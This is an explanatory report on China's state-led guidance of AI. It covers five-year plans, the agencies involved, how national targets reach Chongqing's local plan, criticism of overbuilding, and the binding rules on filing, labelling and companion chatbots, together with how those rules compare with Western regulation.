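# State-led guidance of artificial intelligence in China: its language of safety and ethics, its international reach, and how it compares with Western regulation

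## What state-led guidance of AI means and who does the guiding

State-led guidance of artificial intelligence in China means that the Chinese Communist Party and the central government set a direction for AI and leave ministries, local governments and companies to work out most of the detail. The instruments include five-year plans, binding rules for particular services, technical standards and ethics guidelines. Officials say this approach balances development and safety, and since July 2026 they have had an organization to promote it internationally, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

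The Five-Year Plan, which sets China's economic and social priorities, gives the plainest account of what this guidance is for. The National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. According to the opening sentence of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, the plan lays out the state's intentions, defines the government's priorities, and offers "guidance and regulation for the conduct of social actors", meaning companies, universities and more or less everyone else outside the government. The legislature also adopted a law that day on how to make such plans (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026). Hubei Daily (2026) printed the law's full text, and Article 4 repeats these purposes almost word for word.

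"Macro-guidance" is a convenient English name for an arrangement in which the central authorities set goals, priorities and general principles, and others turn them into action. No official AI doctrine has this name, although Article 5 of the planning law requires plans to be "macro" in character and to guide and constrain more strongly than before.

Chinese officials have their own phrases for state-led guidance. "Top-level design" (顶层设计) means that the centre works out the overall scheme before lower levels begin to carry it out. *National Development Planning Law*, a briefing by the consultancy China Policy, traces the emphasis on it to a party plenum in 2013. State media now apply the phrase to AI, as in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, where Chen and Gu (2026) compare top-level design to the broad strokes of a painting and implementation to the fine ones. "Coordinating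 development and security" (统筹发展和安全) means that officials should pursue growth and protection together. The plan also calls for an effective market alongside a well-functioning government. None of these phrases settles what an official should do when the two halves conflict, so leaders can change which half they emphasise while keeping the same wording.

### Guidance, command and regulation

China's planning commission began on the model of the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, which set output targets and allocated supplies. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, describes how China's five-year plans became less prescriptive after 1979, until by the 2000s they were mainly frameworks of priorities with some specific projects attached. The commission changed its name in 2003 and is now the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC).

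The current plan's headline indicators show how far this has gone. Only eight of the 20 are binding, and those cover schooling, the environment, grain and energy. The innovation targets, such as growth in research spending of more than 7% a year, are "anticipatory". For targets of this sort, the government promises a favourable policy environment and does not assign quotas.

Ordinary regulation tells companies what they must do and lets a regulator punish them for failing. The planning law places its duties on officials and contains no such clause for companies. Under Article 26, local governments and ministries must make policies that fit the plan, and under Article 34, their record in carrying it out counts when superiors judge their performance. Under Article 27, central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks. Companies therefore mostly feel the plan indirectly, through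 what officials decide to fund, buy, permit or obstruct.

In practice, guidance can be hard to distinguish from orders. In November 2026 three agencies jointly issued a plan for new communication networks. It directs telecom operators and technology providers to reorganise their networks around AI, and to explore running AI models on devices at the network's edge, according to ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026). The plan is close to a command for China's big telecom operators, because the state owns them, and a strong hint to private equipment makers about where the contracts will be.

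### Who does the guiding

The party has the leading role in state planning, formally as well as politically. When Li Hongzhong, a vice-chairman of the legislature's standing committee, presented the draft planning law in March 2026, he called guiding development through medium- and long-term plans an important way in which the party governs (Li, 2026, *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*). The party's Central Committee makes recommendations for the plan, the State Council (China's cabinet) organises the drafting, and the legislature approves the text. To change the plan later, the State Council needs the Central Committee's consent before the amendment goes to the legislature.

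Several agencies below the State Council guide AI. The NDRC leads the drafting of the plan and tends to see AI as a source of growth. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and AI services, and cares most about what people read and see. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a think tank that tests and certifies AI systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the early push for AI development and prefers ethics committees inside companies and laboratories. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) described the CAC, the industry ministry's think tank and the science ministry as backing rival approaches and competing for the leadership's attention, with the CAC well ahead.

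The order in which agencies sign a regulation is one measure of their bureaucratic influence. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) read this as evidence of the NDRC's rise.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, does much of the technical writing, with help from companies that the guidance applies to. Alibaba and Huawei, along with leading laboratories and universities, appear in the acknowledgements of its 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*).

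Local governments provide much of the funding and enthusiasm for AI. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, found a mix of restriction and encouragement at the central level but only encouragement at the local level. This is likely because a city that attracts an AI company gains jobs and prestige, while it is mainly the central government that worries about what the company's chatbot might say.

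### Which documents bind

With so many bodies issuing documents, a document's force depends heavily on its type. Legal rank generally follows the rank of the body that enacts the text, according to McLellan, Leung and Qu's *Regulating AI in China* (2024). China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) ranks the constitution first, followed by laws, administrative regulations from the State Council, and the rules of ministries and local authorities. Documents below these levels are not legislation, but they contain much of China's AI policy. The law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in China*, accordingly classes both the 2017 AI development plan and the AI Plus opinions of August 2025, a national programme to spread AI through the economy, as guidance and policy.

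| Document | Usual author | AI example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature or its standing committee | Data Security Law | Binding |
| Departmental rule | CAC or a ministry, often several together | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Binding on the services covered |
| National standard | Committees such as TC260 draft it | Security requirements for generative AI, 2025 | Binding if coded GB; formally voluntary if coded GB/T |
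| Opinion or plan | State Council or ministries | AI Plus opinions, 2025 | Directs officials; no penalties for companies |
| Guideline | TC260 or expert committees | AI Safety Governance Framework | Advisory |
| Speech | Party leaders | Xi Jinping to the Politburo, April 2025 | None in law |

China has no unified AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* instead describes a "small-incision" method, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or risk. The laws in the top row of the table are therefore general data and cybersecurity laws that also apply to AI.

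Political weight does not follow legal rank, so while a company's lawyers should read the table from the top down, its strategists might do better starting at the bottom. Singer and Sheehan compared AI Plus, in the months before the State Council gave it any detail, to a "policy meme", a rallying cry that signalled where the rest of the system should put its resources. Liaoning Province responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Advisory texts can also lead to firmer requirements. Four months after releasing its first safety framework, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, for labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the year.

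### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) can confuse people who read these documents in translation because it means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from people who intend harm). When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers could tell from the new name that its priorities had changed. Standard Chinese usage has *anquan* in both names, so Chinese readers would not see the difference.

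Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University argues that engineers should stop using *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All Anquan Is the Same*), distinguishes the two: safety concerns whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security concerns whether something in the surroundings will harm the system. Zhao's example is a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a countermeasure for every hazard they have identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on a software update and alters how the car perceives the road, a security breach that defeats the makers' safety claim. If the review documents call both problems *anquan*, Zhao argues, reviewers may recheck the list of hazards without considering what an attacker could do. Zhao wants engineers to write *anbao* (安保) for security in new work but would not rename existing laws and standards, so the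 ambiguity in official texts will remain.

Translators have to guess whether a Chinese text means "safety" or "security", and they don't always agree. One set of Chinese requirements for generative AI is known in English as both "Basic Safety Requirements" and "Basic Security Requirements". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives a Chinese think tank's paper the title "AI Security White Paper", although the paper begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, material that most English-speaking researchers would class as safety.

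*Anquan* also has a political sense. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), examined a Chinese standard that lists 31 *anquan* risks for generative AI and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Colville objects that Western researchers see the word, think of rogue AI and conclude that China shares their worries. Sheehan and Singer are more hopeful. They agree that content control has driven China's binding AI rules, but they see the newer attention to weapons and to AI escaping human control as a real addition. The two views are closer than they seem, since regulators can add new risks while still putting political ones first. Neither view supports translating *anquan* without checking the context. In the Five-Year Plan, the indicators under "Security and Safeguards" are grain and energy production capacity, so an official who talks of coordinating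 development and *anquan* may be thinking of grain supplies as much as AI.

### From the 2017 plan to 2026

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 set the aim of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. At first, the plan mostly brought money into the industry. Provinces competed to offer subsidies and research parks, and China's share of global equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to Singer and Sheehan. Regulators largely stayed out of the way until about 2020. The authorities then halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. In August 2021 the CAC published draft rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership felt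 confident enough to regulate strictly at this point because it believed China had largely caught up in AI and because the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence during an economic slump. When the CAC proposed in April 2023 that all training data and outputs of generative AI be true and accurate, scholars objected openly, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. Then in early 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Singer and Sheehan argue that controls loosen when China is weak and tighten when it is strong. By that reasoning, DeepSeek's success should have brought controls back, but the economy was still weak, which favoured keeping them loose. The government has since promoted AI while strengthening its safety language. It launched AI Plus in detail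 in August 2025. Xi had told the Politburo that April that AI could bring "unprecedented risks and challenges", which, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #20*, was the Chinese government's first use of that phrase about AI. TC260's framework of September 2025 discussed loss of human control at some length. The document index zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* dates a third version of the framework to 14 September 2026, with State Council opinions on AI and employment following in October. The cycle theory fits the years up to 2025 well, but those years cover only three periods, and the theory gives no clear forecast for the present one.

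### Is it "state-controlled"?

It is hard to dispute that the Chinese state controls what chatbots may say, but state control doesn't adequately explain who builds AI in China and why. Many observers would still describe the whole arrangement as state control. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, for example, describes a system in which control of information is a core design requirement.

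Cheng (2025), in the working paper *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examines the state's relationship with private AI companies as investor, regulator and customer. As an investor, the state is a non-controlling shareholder with indirect influence. As regulators, local governments rely more on financial support than on coercion to align companies with central goals. The common belief that companies freely use government data is doubtful, because legal limits apply and companies often have reasons to prefer other data. Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo reach a similar view of the wider internet sector in their book *Governing Digital China*. *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces their argument that companies such as Tencent and Alibaba have become essential partners of the state.

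The media scholar Haiqing Yu offers better terms in *China's Approach to AI* (2026), which starts from the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Yu calls the building work "infrastructural statecraft" and the show "managed pluralism". Much of the stage is physical. Planners site wind and solar bases together with data centres, and a national project begun in 2022 shifts computing to western provinces where land and power are cheap. Procurement mandates and tax breaks also guarantee some demand for Chinese chips. Companies compete on this stage, and provinces and cities compete to host them.

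DeepSeek is a good test of the phrase. It was a little-known start-up with ties to a hedge fund, and according to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders seemed surprised by what their developers had achieved, which suggests that the government did not control the AI industry in any strong sense. But once DeepSeek was famous, provincial authorities reportedly began screening its prospective investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The state doesn't need to own shares to do any of this, so Cheng's finding about shareholdings, even if sound, cannot settle how much control there is. The industry is pluralistic, but the state still manages it and can do so quickly, without a published rule.

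China Policy's *Two Sessions* interprets the 2026 planning law as an effort to take back the discretion that local governments and ministries had used to adjust plans to suit their own preferences. If the law works, provinces will have less room to improvise, and this improvisation accounts for a good part of the variety that Yu describes.

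## How national plans turn into ministry and city targets

Following a single AI priority from a speech to a city's list of targets is one way to judge how much discretion ministries and cities have. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, held its first study session on AI since October 2018. These sessions take place about every six weeks and combine a lecture by an outside expert, in this case Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, with a speech by Xi Jinping. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi asked for home-grown chips and basic software, for AI to spread through industry, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The last phrase is distinctive enough to recognise when later documents repeat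 it.

### One phrase in five documents

The State Council repeated the phrase in August 2025 in its AI Plus opinions, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full. The National Development and Reform Commission then gave the legislature its annual report, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), on 5 March 2026. A week later the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government, which governs more than 30 million people in the south-west, issued its own AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), on 31 July.

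| Date | Document | Wording on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | Technology monitoring, early warning for risks, emergency response |
| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | The same three parts |
| 5 March 2026 | NDRC annual report | A "system for preventing and controlling AI safety risks", without the three parts |
| 12 March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Safety monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response, alongside "full lifecycle" risk management |
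| July 2026 | Chongqing AI plan | Monitoring of what models can do; neither the three-part system nor lifecycle risk management |

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) matches the national plan's safety language to Xi's remarks and finds many of its sentences on AI development nearly word for word in the AI Plus opinions. Xi and the State Council wanted officials to monitor the technology, but the plan calls for monitoring *anquan*, which could be narrower or broader. The plan also adds risk management over AI's whole lifecycle, from development to retirement, though it only says to "promote the establishment" of this and sets no deadline. The paper found just three concrete examples of risks in the plan: data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information.

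Chongqing's safety chapter has no early-warning or emergency-response system for AI, although parts of the national wording appear elsewhere in the document. "Full lifecycle" describes the protection of users' personal information. "Early warning and emergency response" appears in a passage on using AI to warn of problems with pipes, bridges, tunnels and the power supply. The city's drafters could easily have copied the national sentence, and they don't explain why they left it out. They may have considered emergencies caused by AI models to be the central government's responsibility, which would be reasonable.

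### A percentage and a testing base

The State Council's AI Plus opinions call for adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This category includes AI phones, computers, cars and software that carries out tasks for its user. The opinions do not define adoption, so the percentages could refer to people, households or companies.

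The Five-Year Plan omits these percentages, and none of its 20 headline indicators concerns AI directly. The nearest is the share of core digital industries in the economy, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. Chen's commentary in the business magazine Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, however, described AI as the plan's "organizing logic" in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Both readings have some support, since AI Plus has its own chapter, with a box listing its six areas of work, but the chapter sets no numerical targets.

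Chongqing took the 90% target from the State Council's opinions, with the same wording and deadline. The Five-Year Plan is supposed to rank above such documents, and the city's planners cite Chongqing's local version of it as their basis, but they had to look outside it for a number.

A third item, the State Council's call for a batch of national AI pilot bases, went further than the phrase or the percentage because it led to facilities. The bases are shared sites with computing power, data and models where companies can try out products before selling them widely. In a question-and-answer session published with the opinions, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) named manufacturing, healthcare, transport, finance and energy among the fields. By March 2026, the NDRC had reported that work on a batch of bases had begun and that the government had issued AI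 Plus implementing opinions for ten fields.

Chongqing is building the national base for human-resources services. Around it, the city wants recruitment software, an assistant for headhunters and a specialised model for the whole industry. These plans are far more specific than anything Xi said in April 2025, but they are a fairly natural result of the central government awarding national bases that cities want.

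### Chongqing's targets and who must meet them

The city's plan has 13 targets. A selection gives the flavour:

| Target | 2025 | 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of core "intelligent economy" industries | No figure | 250 billion yuan | Anticipatory |
| Adoption of AI devices and agents | No figure | 90% | Anticipatory |
| AI computing power available for allocation | 30,000 petaflops | 150,000 petaflops | Anticipatory |
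| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Anticipatory |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | Anticipatory |
| Illegal information in training data | No figure | At most 5% | Binding |
| Generated content that passes checks | No figure | At least 90% | Binding |

The only two binding targets concern content. But a note under the table describes all the indicators as guidance on direction and a reference for policy, which makes it hard to know what "binding" adds. The note also says that the indicators do not cap the number of companies that may enter an industry, which is useful to investors.

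The two targets that matter most for growth, industry size and adoption, have no starting figure. The plan's last chapter helps explain why, because the city still has to "establish and improve" a statistical system for the intelligent economy, in line with national arrangements. Chongqing has therefore set a 250-billion-yuan target before settling how to measure it. Its officials will have some say in what counts toward the target in 2030, and they are unlikely to define it narrowly.

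In the safety chapter, the city promises to classify uses of AI by setting and level of risk, with strict entry conditions for dangerous uses and leniency for the rest. It also wants a regulatory sandbox, limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, and routine checks on the chips, code libraries and open-source models that local products depend on. A cybersecurity system would include a "circuit breaker" and "one-click control", but the city does not explain what would trigger the breaker or who could use the control. It assigns no agency, budget or deadline to any item in the chapter.

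In the covering notice, the city directs every district and county government and every municipal department to carry out the plan, but the published text does not assign any target to a named department. A municipal AI Plus coordination mechanism coordinates their work. The city promises a mid-term and a final evaluation, and may adjust tasks along the way. It is more specific about industries, listing the districts it will support in each.

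### Why officials follow the signals

The plan imposes few obligations, but officials pay attention to it partly because it counts in their performance reviews, so its figures can influence them without being enforceable. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German think tank MERICS shortly before the plan's adoption, treats the 70% and 90% figures as aspirations that show party officials and companies where Beijing expects their effort. In March 2026, NDRC minister Zheng Shanjie gave them another figure when he projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, and mayors who hear that will want to know their city's share.

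Financial support follows the same path from national plans to specific measures. In 2025, Xi listed tax, government purchasing and finance among the tools to use, and the State Council's opinions added state investment funds and ways of sharing losses. The Five-Year Plan was a little more concrete and included government purchase or rental of computing power as a service. The National Development and Reform Commission reported that a national venture capital fund had started work in 2025, with three regional funds under it, and that AI was among the fields they invest in.

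Banks are probably the larger source of funding. Triolo reported in March 2026 that some big Chinese banks were aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. Their loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. That total covers technology firms of every kind, so the AI share could be modest.

Chongqing passes these incentives down another level. It offers vouchers for computing time and plans vouchers for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. It encourages banks to create "computing loans" and to accept algorithms and data rights as collateral. Districts can offer free or discounted office space to one-person AI companies. Nobody has ordered the districts or companies to do anything, but a district on the city's list for robotics can cite its listing when it seeks a loan, and so can a robotics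 company that moves there.

The weakness of such a system is that officials will tend to deliver whatever their superiors can count. By 2030 Chongqing wants 50 "future factories", 50 "future schools", 30 "future hospitals", 20 "future markets" and 5 "future farms", all labelled "AI+". An inspector can verify that each one exists without checking whether the factories' production costs have fallen.

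### The criticism: waste and duplication

Data centres are the standard example of what these targets lead to. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, describes local governments racing to build them to meet regional and national targets, often with little attention to whether the local grid could cope or anyone needed the computing power. State-owned companies and government agencies made things worse by running their own servers. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank's figure of about 28% for China's use of cloud services, against roughly 60% in the United States. Many small, scattered installations compete for a limited supply of AI chips, so some chips go to places that cannot use them well.

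This account explains the incentives persuasively, but its evidence on the amount of idle capacity is weaker. The 28% figure covers cloud services and is of little use for estimating how many machines stand idle. The National Development and Reform Commission counted about 13.73 million standard server racks in use in 2025, and reported a thirtyfold rise in daily requests to large models over the year. Neither source gives a utilisation rate for data centres, which is needed to test the argument. The growth in requests suggests that demand is catching up in some places, but greater use of a popular chatbot does not help an underused data centre in a remote county if it has the wrong chips.

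Duplication is easier to document, because local governments publish it. Chongqing supports clusters in "embodied intelligence" (robots and other machines with AI in them) in 14 of its districts and development zones, and smart-car clusters in 12. One zone, Liangjiang New Area, is on the list for all five of the city's favoured industries. Fourteen robotics clusters is a lot for one municipality, though some of this may be sensible, since a robot maker needs suppliers of motors and sensors nearby, if not all in the same district. Other provinces work from the same national documents. The Five-Year Plan's box on new industries includes embodied intelligence, low-altitude aircraft and brain-computer interfaces, and all three appear in Chongqing's plan.

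The central government accepts much of the criticism. In August 2025 the NDRC official who explained AI Plus complained of too much emphasis on hardware and of fragmented applications, and promised to prevent "superficial or herd-like behavior". The Five-Year Plan calls for curbing "involution", the Chinese term for competition in which everyone spends more and nobody gets ahead, and warns against building infrastructure too far ahead of demand.

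Arcesati's broader complaint is that the leadership treats AI as a cure for almost everything, from an ageing population to climate change. Local governments short of cash are joining in while many AI companies struggle to make a profit. Arcesati suggests measuring success by growth in output per worker in each industry rather than by the number of robots installed. This criticism applies to Chongqing's plan, since none of its 13 indicators measures productivity. The national plan does have an indicator for output per worker, which should grow faster than the economy, but it covers the whole workforce and cannot isolate the effect of AI.

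The last criticism concerns research. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in the DigiChina collection that state-run universities and institutes produce a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in America. The people who make the discoveries therefore often don't know what customers want. The previous plan had a single line about making companies the main force in innovation, while the new one has a chapter on it.

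Murphy takes the promotion as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse. It could equally mean that the leadership has lost patience with a problem that has stayed the same. The remedies in the chapter include giving companies more influence over national research projects and letting small firms use university inventions first and pay later. Murphy asks who will decide which companies receive the data from state-funded projects; the plan does not specify this.

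### Whether the centre can correct course

The main reply to all this is that the state can also stop a rush it has started. Schaefer reads the plan's call for the "orderly" construction of computing facilities as Beijing taking back control over where they go. The other part of the correction is a national computing network, which pools capacity and sends work to data centres with room to spare. The National Development and Reform Commission calls it version 2.0 of the project that moved computing to the western provinces. Schaefer thinks this is a good use of state power because the government can get more out of the chips China already has, but can do little to speed up the making of advanced chips, which is now an engineering problem.

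The planners are also trying to limit local incentives. The NDRC told the legislature that in 2025 it had effectively curbed the worst bidding wars for investment. In the same report it promised a list of the incentives that local governments may and may not offer, which suggests that the work was not complete.

Chongqing offers an early look at how the correction travels. The city will connect its computing facilities to the national monitoring system, refit small, old data centres to save energy, and run new ones mostly on green power. It also intends to increase its AI computing power fivefold. Where the Five-Year Plan only has the government studying the case for very large computing clusters, Chongqing encourages companies to build clusters of 10,000 chips. And where the national chapter on infrastructure opens with the formula "moderately ahead, not excessively ahead", Chongqing's section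 on computing keeps the first half and drops the second. (To be fair, so does the national plan's own heading for digital infrastructure.)

Chongqing's expansion is not necessarily wasteful, because the city belongs to one of the national computing hubs, where Beijing wants data centres. A city outside the hubs that promised its own data centre and then cancelled it would be better evidence that Beijing can correct the overbuilding. Until there are such cases, that claim rests mostly on Beijing's stated intention to do so.

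Another reply is that some duplication is deliberate. In its 2026 report, the NDRC promises to fight involution, but a few lines later it encourages emerging industries to keep "moderately redundant" capacity for the sake of competition and innovation. Solar power is the obvious precedent. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in the DigiChina collection that China installed 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 in 2025, and that its manufacturers can now make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. This excess capacity has made solar panels very cheap worldwide, but the NDRC has also had to step in against what it calls irrational competition in the industry.

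The comparison with solar panels is encouraging for robots and AI phones, which companies can also export. It works less well for data centres, which can't be shipped abroad when there are too many and whose chips soon fall behind newer ones. Surplus panels can go to Pakistan and generate electricity for decades.

Defenders of the system can also point to China's AI models. According to Chen, Chinese developers made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models on 10 March 2026, second only to American developers. The best-known developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are companies. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and Moonshot is expected to follow. Any money local governments wasted on data centres did not prevent this. Zhipu's history also weakens Murphy's point for language models, because the company began in a laboratory at Tsinghua University and became a business without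 great trouble.

DeepSeek's success is a slightly awkward defence of planning, because it seems to have caught the leadership off guard. It is better evidence that the state left room for private companies than that it chose the right ones. Under AI Plus, the state has to get hospitals, factories and government offices to use AI models and pay for them, which is a different task. Government purchasing can create demand for a while, but if the expected savings don't appear, the losses will fall partly on local budgets and partly on the banks that followed the state's signals.

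## How binding AI rules are written, applied and enforced

A company that offers AI to the Chinese public must obey binding rules as well as follow the signals in national plans, and it often needs the regulator's agreement before launching. Regulators have written these rules for one kind of service at a time, an approach lawyers call vertical regulation. China does not yet have horizontal regulation, a single law covering all uses of AI.

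### Five sets of rules

| Rules on | In force | Services covered | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Feeds, rankings and other algorithmic selections | Filing of algorithms; platforms must label synthetic content that arrives without a label |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | AI-made or AI-altered text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | Visible and hidden labels; consent before editing a person's face or voice |
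| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Chatbots and other generators open to the public | Security assessment and filing before launch |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated content of every kind | Duties for app stores, platforms and users; a mandatory technical standard |
| Human-like companion services | July 2026 | Services offering continuous emotional interaction | Intervention in a crisis; limits for minors |

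The CAC issued each set of rules jointly with two to six other agencies. New rules normally leave the older ones in force, so a chatbot that recommends posts, makes pictures and acts as a romantic partner could come under all five sets.

Labelling shows how a vague duty becomes a precise one. Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* traces the duty to a 2019 regulation on online audio and video, which required "prominent" labels on deepfakes but set no technical standard for prominence. The synthetic media rules extended labelling to text and images, and divided labels into marks that users can see and data hidden in the file. In 2025 the CAC and its partners added a national standard, the first mandatory one for AI, which specifies details such as the width of a watermark. The main advantage of this vertical method is that regulators had six years to work out what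 they wanted, though companies have to keep track of all the versions.

### How a chatbot gets to launch

A company in Shanghai that builds a chatbot only for its own staff can start using it straight away, because the generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A public chatbot has to go through filing if it has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". This description can fit a general chatbot as well as a political forum, since a chatbot that talks to thousands of people about any topic can influence opinion. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian treats filing as compulsory for every public-facing model.

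The procedure then depends on whose model the chatbot uses. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), an application that directly calls a model already on file, such as a start-up's chatbot built on a larger company's model, needs only a registration with the local regulator. Our Shanghai company trained its own model, so it needs a full national filing.

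The company does much of the testing itself. It has to show how the chatbot avoids the 31 risks, including political ones, in TC260's standard for generative AI. It also submits a library of sensitive keywords and its evaluation datasets, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's standards are formally voluntary, but regulators treat them as requirements when they review a filing.

The standards can be very specific. One on data annotation, the human labelling that developers use to train models, requires at least 200 fine-tuning examples for each risk. Its final version lowered the share of all annotations that must concern security from 30% in the draft to 3%.

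The company submits its application to the Shanghai office of the CAC. That office forwards it to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a WIRED article. Provincial offices also run assessments and differ in strictness, according to Oxford China Policy Lab. A company's location may therefore affect how long it waits.

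A foreign model can cause more serious trouble. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* warns that companies which finish a product before considering filing may find that their overseas model or corporate structure cannot support the process. AppInChina sells filing services, so it has some interest in making this sound difficult. Apple released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, but Yicai reported that it only appeared among Shanghai's newly filed services in July 2026. Filing was probably only part of the delay, since Apple also needed a Chinese partner.

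By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing and local regulators had registered 435 applications. More than half of the filings and three-quarters of the registrations came in 2025. Shanghai announced another 21 filed services between 1 June and 27 July 2026. Qian worked with more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, from a registry that contains several datasets for different types of service.

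Once the chatbot is public, the company must label the content it generates, handle complaints, stop illegal output and correct the model that produced it. All generated content must carry a hidden label, and content that might confuse the public must also carry a visible one. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, in which case the company must set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and keep a log for at least six months.

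Many of the penalties in the generative AI rules come from other laws. Misusing personal data, for example, can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover under the Personal Information Protection Law. Where no other law applies, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly, order corrections or suspend the service. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a company that does not file risks losing the service altogether, particularly if the service has many users or produces illegal content.

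### Is filing a licence?

ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* points out that two leading scholars disagree about whether companies need a licence before launch. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese technology regulation, cites lawyers who say that many companies now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment concludes essentially the opposite. Sheehan seems closer to the truth for a company with its own model, because a regulator has to approve the filing and can take down a service that doesn't have one. Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration of applications.

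Regulators have a legal reason to avoid the word "licence". China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating licences through departmental rules, and all five sets of AI rules are departmental rules. The law also requires an agency that refuses a licence to give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. If regulators keep returning a company's filing with requests for more material, the company may never receive a refusal it can appeal.

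### How the companion rules changed

In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic AI interaction services", meaning AI friends, partners and confidants. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compared the two texts and found that regulators had softened several requirements for companies and strengthened protections for children.

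The draft covered all "human-like" AI, which could have included an AI homework tutor. The final rules apply only to services that provide continuous emotional interaction, and they exclude educational and productivity tools. Regulators also added childcare and support for special populations to the uses they want to encourage, and put the word "promotion" in the title of the chapter on services.

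The most consequential change was dropping the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final version instead requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures", including offering help and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. To meet the original requirement, a large provider would have needed trained people on duty all night. Users in crisis who have no suitable contact lose a protection, although an untrained employee might not have helped them much.

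By contrast, regulators tightened the rules for minors. Companies may not offer them virtual partners, virtual family members or other intimate relationships. They need parental consent for users under 14, and they must build separate modes for different age groups instead of the single "minor mode" in the draft. The rules also newly prohibit content that could lead children to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions. All these protections depend on companies knowing which users are minors, and lonely teenagers have a strong incentive to lie about their age.

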